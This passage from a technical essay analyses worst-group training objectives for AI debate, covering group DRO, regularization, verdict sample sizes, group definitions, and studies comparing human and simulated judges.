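| Bird type | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair color | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Language inference | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

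On language inference, neither early stopping nor group DRO helped much alone, but together they raised worst-group accuracy by about 12 points. When both methods used early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than ordinary training's across the three tasks.

Group DRO has little effect under full training because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group. It is then nearly optimal under both the average and worst-group objectives, even if it has only memorized the small group's examples. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) proves a version of this for very wide networks. Under several technical conditions, a regularized network trained with group weights makes nearly the same predictions as an ordinary one unless the regularization noticeably worsens its fit to the training data.

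A debater can't fit the training data perfectly, because it can't win every debate against a capable opponent or please every group when groups have opposed values. The expected-win and worst-group objectives can therefore favor different debaters even after long training. But a debater could still learn which phrases work on the ten judges who represent a small group, and then do worse with new judges from that group.

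In another of Piratla and colleagues' experiments, three groups needed slightly different rules, and the middle group's rule was the best compromise. The groups had 499, 499 and 2 training examples. Group DRO split its weight equally between the two outer groups, so two examples received half the weight. Its worst-group test loss was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the method that favored the middle group.

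The KL penalty may be the closest counterpart to early stopping for debaters, since both keep a model near its starting point. Zhai's result suggests that the penalty should be strong enough to visibly lower training win rates. When Coste and colleagues scored answers by the lowest score from several reward models, adding a small KL penalty removed the remaining overoptimization.

However, different kinds of regularization aren't interchangeable. Sagawa and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty on the size of the network's weights, which worked well on the image tasks but gave similar or worse results on language inference. That penalty pulls the weights toward zero, whereas a KL penalty pulls the model's outputs toward those of the starting model, so its failure on language inference doesn't show that a KL penalty would fail too. Wang and colleagues leave out the KL penalty and instead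 assume more uncertainty in the reward as the model drifts from its starting point.

Sagawa and colleagues also corrected for group size by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. On the bird task with a strong weight penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. A debate trainer could subtract a similar amount from each group's win rate, but n_g should count different judges rather than verdicts, because a hundred verdicts from the same judge provide little evidence of how the rest of the group would vote.

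Choosing how much to regularize requires judges held out of training, and a small group may not have enough of them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied group DRO to image classifiers that already relied on shortcuts. In most of their tests, each minority group had eight examples for training and two for choosing between versions of the model. Worst-group accuracy rose from 1.8% to 50.3% in one task with artificial images, but fell from 7.3% to 4.8% in one version of a smile-recognition task.

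When Delzer and Bender repeated the smile test with automatically generated group labels, worst-group accuracy was 40.8%, even though only 20% of the images automatically assigned to one minority group belonged there. They think such fluctuations most likely come from having only two examples per minority group for choosing between models. With two examples, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

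### Objectives between the average and the minimum

Some of these failures happen because the worst-group objective can put all the weight on one group. A trainer could instead use an objective that gives extra weight to groups with low win rates but still counts the others. The table applies four such objectives to the original running example, against the common-ground opponent.

| Objective | Majority appeal | Minority appeal | Common ground |
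|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wins | **0.54** | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Expected wins with a floor of 0.40 | Not allowed | Not allowed | **0.50** |
| Mean of the worst 75% of judges | **0.52** | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the worst 50% of judges | 0.48 | 0.30 | **0.50** |
| Smoothed minimum, τ = 0.5 | **0.52** | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed minimum, τ = 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | **0.50** |
| Product of win rates | 0.18 | 0.18 | **0.25** |
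| Lowest win rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.50** |

With a **per-group floor**, the trainer maximizes expected wins subject to w_g ≥ f in every group. When f is 0.40, common ground is the only one of the three approaches that meets the floor. But a debater that can mix approaches does better by using the majority appeal in half its debates and common ground in the rest. It wins 55% of debates in the large group and 40% in the small one, for an average of 52%.

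Judges who flip coins satisfy any win-rate floor up to 0.50, so they get no extra weight. A group that no debater can win is still a problem. If the floor is above the group's best possible win rate, no debater can meet it, and a procedure that keeps raising the group's weight until its win rate reaches the floor will never stop. The trainer could set a lower floor for that group. In self-play, every group's win rate is 0.50, so a floor at or below that level has no effect unless the trainer measures win rates against a fixed opponent.

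A softer objective averages the debater's win rate over only the worst fraction of judges. The trainer ranks judges by the debater's win rate with each of them and maximizes the average over the lowest fraction α. When α is 1, this is the expected-win objective. In the example, if judges within each group vote alike, the majority appeal is best when α is above 0.6, and common ground is best below that.

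This objective limits the weight of any group to its share divided by α. If 5% of the judges flip coins and α is 0.5, they can have at most 10% of the weight. The trainer also doesn't need group labels. Zhai and colleagues prove that if α is the share of the smallest group, no group's average loss can exceed that of the worst fraction α.

However, the trainer needs enough verdicts from each judge to estimate that judge's win rate. The formula wouldn't work on single verdicts, because each approach in the example loses at least 46% of its debates. The worst 20% of verdicts would then all be losses, and every approach would score zero.

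**A smoothed minimum.** The trainer maximizes

−τ · log(Σ_g p_g · exp(−w_g/τ))

where the temperature τ determines how much the lowest win rates dominate. The result approaches the lowest win rate as τ approaches zero and the average as τ grows. In the example, the best approach changes from the majority appeal to common ground when τ falls below about 0.22.

Each group's weight is proportional to p_g · exp(−w_g/τ), so it depends on current win rates and doesn't build up over time. If 5% of judges decide by coin flip and the debater wins 60% of its debates with the others, the coin-flippers' weight is about 13% at a temperature of 0.1, however long training lasts. In the usual worst-group procedure, weights do build up, so a constant gap between win rates has the same effect as lowering the temperature every round.

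A low temperature also magnifies noise. When τ is 0.1, an error of 0.10 in a group's estimated win rate changes its weight relative to the others by a factor of 2.7, compared with 1.2 when τ is 0.5. Wang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their smoothed maximum, where a lower temperature gives a closer approximation but makes sample estimates less reliable.

Multiplying the group win rates rewards proportional gains. Raising one group's win rate by 10%, from 0.20 to 0.22, can't make up for a fall from 0.60 to 0.40 in another group. Groups whose win rates are the same for every debater, such as coin-flippers, multiply every score by the same number and so don't affect the ranking. Common ground still has the highest product when the hostile group from the earlier table is included.

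The product also has a weakness when a group's win rate is near zero. Each group's influence on the debater's update is proportional to its responsiveness divided by its win rate, so a small error in estimating a very low win rate can greatly change the update. If the debater wins no debates in one group's batch, the estimated product is zero regardless of the results in other groups. The trainer can reduce this problem by using running averages of the win rates and adding a small constant to each.

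The plain product also gives every group the same exponent regardless of size, so splitting one group into two identical ones doubles its influence. Raising each win rate to the power of its group's share of the pool avoids this, but in the example the majority appeal then scores highest again, at 0.52 against 0.50 for common ground.

In self-play, the plain product removes two of the three equilibria that the worst-group objective allows in the example. If both debaters use the majority appeal, each scores 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. A debater gains by switching to common ground, which scores 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. The same calculation applies to the minority appeal, so common ground is the only one of the three approaches that is stable against a copy of itself.

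## What worst-group training costs

Worst-group training, like most of the softer objectives, requires a separate win rate for each group, so the trainer has to collect more verdicts than under the expected-win objective and decide which group each judge belongs to. The resulting debater may also win less often on average.

### Counting the verdicts

If a debater wins a fraction w of its debates, an estimate of w from n independent verdicts has a standard error of

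√(w(1 − w)/n)

When w is near 0.50, estimating its average over the whole pool with a standard error of 0.025 takes 400 verdicts, however many groups the pool contains. Measuring each of eight groups equally well takes 3,200 in total. Even then, a 5-point gap between two groups is only 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, because both estimates are uncertain.

Drawing judges at random greatly increases the number of verdicts needed when a group is small. It takes about 8,000 draws to get 400 verdicts from a group with 5% of the judges. A trainer who knows each judge's group in advance can draw from the groups separately and stop at 3,200 in total. The trainer still has to find judges from the 5% group, but a short screening survey is cheaper than a debate. If each judge votes on ten debates, 40 members are enough, and finding them would mean screening about 800 people.

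However, repeated verdicts from the same judges give a less precise estimate of the win rate than the same number of verdicts from different judges would. Suppose ten judges supply all 400 verdicts, and the debater's true win rate varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is then 0.040 instead of 0.025, and more verdicts from the same ten people can't bring it below 0.032.

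Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured a similar effect by resampling existing human ratings. They asked how many ratings it takes to distinguish a model from a slightly degraded copy. In one dataset, the same raters had labeled social media comments in batches of 20. When the resampling kept raters and batches together, the number of ratings needed rose by a factor of two to five, depending on the measure. (These factors are rough, because they tested only a few budgets.)

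### Showing one debate to several judges

The trainer can also run fewer debates by showing each transcript to one judge from every group. With eight groups, 400 debates then supply all 3,200 verdicts. Comparisons between groups also become more precise, because every group sees the same questions and speeches. But an unusually easy set of questions would raise all eight estimates together, and adding judges wouldn't reveal the error.

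Showing a transcript to several judges from the same group saves less. Suppose five members of a group judge each of 80 debates, with a correlation of 0.3 between their votes on the same debate. By the formula given earlier for correlated judges, these 400 verdicts are worth about 182 independent ones. Adding more judges from the group could never make the 80 debates worth more than 267 independent verdicts.

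Studies of human ratings mostly support using more debates instead. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found the same for a measure that counts wins, but two other measures benefited more from extra ratings per item.

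### What learning theory says

Learning theorists have studied how much data it takes to find a model that does well on several distributions at once. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, showed that the number of groups can add to the cost of learning instead of multiplying it. To get within ε of the best possible worst-group loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm needs a number of examples on the order of

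(log|H| + k · log(k/δ)) / ε²

where |H| is the number of candidate models and k is the number of groups. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. If log|H| is 1,000, k is 8 and δ is 0.05, the numerator is about 1,040. Learning each group separately would make it at least 8,000.

The algorithm keeps one set of weights on the models and another on the groups. At each step, it picks a group according to the group weights, draws one example from it, and uses that example to score every model. To update the group weights, it draws one example from each of the k groups and reuses this batch for k steps. Each step therefore uses two examples on average, however many groups there are.

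Later work extended the result to infinite sets of classifiers, where the learner needs about (d + k)/ε² samples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the set of classifiers is. With the best known methods, a learner that fixes its sampling plan in advance needs about dk/ε² samples. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, show that a learner can reach the lower number by revising its plan only about √k times, ignoring logarithmic factors.

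Even when groups share data, checking the result in each group takes additional examples. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, consider the case where labels are noisy and one classifier is best for every group. Learning from a single group then takes only about d/ε examples. With k groups, they prove that the learner needs about k/ε² more, unless learning each group separately takes fewer examples. The learner needs these because it has to verify that its classifier is nearly optimal in each group, and distinguishing an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε takes about 1/ε² noisy labels. The 400 verdicts per group in the debate budget follow the same 1/ε² rule.

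The savings on learning are unlikely to carry over to debate. In classification, one labeled example can be used to score every candidate model, but a verdict applies only to the speeches the judge heard. Each debater needs its own debates, so comparing ten debaters in eight groups could take 32,000 verdicts. The theory also assumes fixed data distributions, as the convergence proof for group DRO does, so it doesn't cover self-play. And it assumes the learner can draw fresh examples from any group on demand, which a trainer can't do once a small group runs out of willing judges.

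The theorem's guarantee is also for a random mixture of models. For a single classifier built by majority vote, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao prove that the worst-group loss is at most twice the best possible, plus ε. In the running example, the best worst-group loss is 0.50, so this limit is above 1, the highest possible loss.

A version of the algorithm adapted to neural networks may still be useful. It samples groups according to their weights, instead of sampling evenly and scaling the updates. With standard regularization, using it in place of ordinary group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 86.4% on the bird task and from 41.7% to 88.9% on hair color. But on language inference with early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 43.1%, so the method is not a safe replacement.

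### Deciding who belongs to which group

The simplest way to form groups is to survey judges about their politics, religion or values. These labels are cheap to collect, and the trainer has them before the first debate. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) similarly require that the choice of which model judges to call for each item depend only on information available before the call. But judges who give the same survey answers may still vote differently on debates.

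Clustering judges by their past verdicts, as in MaxMin-RLHF, can find groups that no survey question covers. But it requires many verdicts from each judge and can also find groups that don't exist. Suppose every judge votes at random on 20 debates, and the trainer splits the pool in half by how often each judge voted for the debater. The debater will appear to win about 59% of its debates in one half and 41% in the other. The trainer can avoid this mistake by clustering judges by the answers they favor and measuring win rates on new verdicts.

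The third option is to have a language model play members of each group. The trainer then knows every judge's label and can get as many verdicts as needed, but the groups are only as realistic as the model's portrayal of them.

Where the trainer draws the group boundaries can change which group is worst, whichever method the trainer uses. The table divides the running example's pool in three ways. Because the opponent argues from common ground, a common-ground debater has a win rate of 0.50 in every group under any division.

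| Division of the pool | Majority appeal's win rates | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Large group (80%), small group (20%) | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Large group split into 60% and 20%, small group (20%) | 0.75, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Two age groups, each with the same mix of values | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.54 |

In the second row, a quarter of the large group dislikes the majority appeal, so the worst group is now part of the former majority. In the third row, the groups are unrelated to how judges vote. The majority appeal is then best under the worst-group objective too, and the small group gets no protection.

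Splitting a group can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, because at least one part must do no better than the whole. It also leaves fewer verdicts for each group. If the trainer divides 3,200 verdicts among 32 groups instead of eight, each group has 100 and the standard error doubles to 0.05, so the minimum is more likely to be low by chance. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for individual judges. Spreading the comparisons over more judges made the ranking of models less accurate when there were few comparisons and more accurate when there were many.

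### Can simulated judges stand in for people?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges on the same kind of debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three rounds. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

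The researchers divided the 507 human participants by whether they started with a right or wrong general belief about the topic, for instance about whether supersonic aircraft exist. They also prompted language models to hold one belief or the other. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement in the single-judge debates.

| Judges | Initial belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
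| People | Right | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| People | Wrong | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Right | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Wrong | 13.1% | 8.1% |

Overall, the accuracy of the 92 people who judged a debate alone rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), but the gain was not significant within either belief group. In consultancy, with a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate judges started about ten points lower, so their final lead of about nine points is smaller than the 19-point difference in gains.

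Other models behaved differently from Claude Sonnet 4. Among judges given the wrong belief, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with GPT-5.2. Among judges with no assigned belief, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 79.0% with Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not quite significant. Both models already answered about 85% of the questions correctly, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little.

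The simulated groups were also more stereotyped than the human ones. Across the human experiments, people's first answers matched their general belief 67% of the time, while the figures in the table imply about 89% for Claude Sonnet 4. A trainer using these simulated judges could therefore overestimate how divided the pool is and give up arguments that real judges would have accepted.

Increasing the panels of simulated judges from three to seven models did not significantly improve final accuracy. By contrast, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined the votes of three people who had read the same debate, weighting each vote by confidence.

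The study has important limits for this purpose because its questions were factual, nobody trained the debaters, and experts didn't check the statements. The prompts also told the simulated judges to answer from their assigned belief but revise it if given strong reasons, and the judges may have treated these instructions as contradictory. On questions of value, a simulated group would have to prefer the same speeches as the real group, not just match its average vote, because two groups can favor an answer equally often but respond to different arguments.

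The main reason to use simulated judges is that human verdicts are expensive. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people to get 507 usable responses, and paid an average of £16.93 an hour in the main debate condition. At that rate, and assuming a debate takes ten minutes to judge, 3,200 verdicts would cost about £9,000. Collecting that many verdicts fifty times during training would cost about £450,000. A trainer could use simulated judges for most of the training and pay for human verdicts at a few checkpoints, but would have to discard the simulation if people responded to different speeches than the simulated judges did.

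### The price in average wins

Switching from the majority appeal to common ground lowers the average win rate from 0.54 to 0.50 against the common-ground opponent in the running example. The debater gives up two wins in the large group for each extra win in the small one, so the switch is worthwhile only if a win in the small group is worth at least twice as much as a win in the large one.

A trainer might accept this if small-group members could make up more than one third of the debater's later audience, since common ground would then have the higher average. A trainer might also accept it if the debater has to win over both groups. If the debater needs the votes of one judge from each group, and the two judges vote independently, the majority appeal succeeds 18% of the time and common ground 25%.

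The trade is harder to justify if the small group's judges vote at random or reject the debater on factual questions because they are misinformed. A trainer who wants some protection with a smaller drop in the average could use the floor of 0.40 described earlier, which keeps the average at 0.52.

The small group's gain is easier to measure than the loss in average win rate. Detecting a 4-point difference in average win rate at two standard errors takes about 1,250 verdicts on each debater, while the small group's improvement from 0.30 to 0.50 would show up with about 50 verdicts on each debater from that group. A trainer with a few hundred verdicts could therefore confirm that the win rate had risen with the small group without being able to tell how much it had fallen with the other judges.
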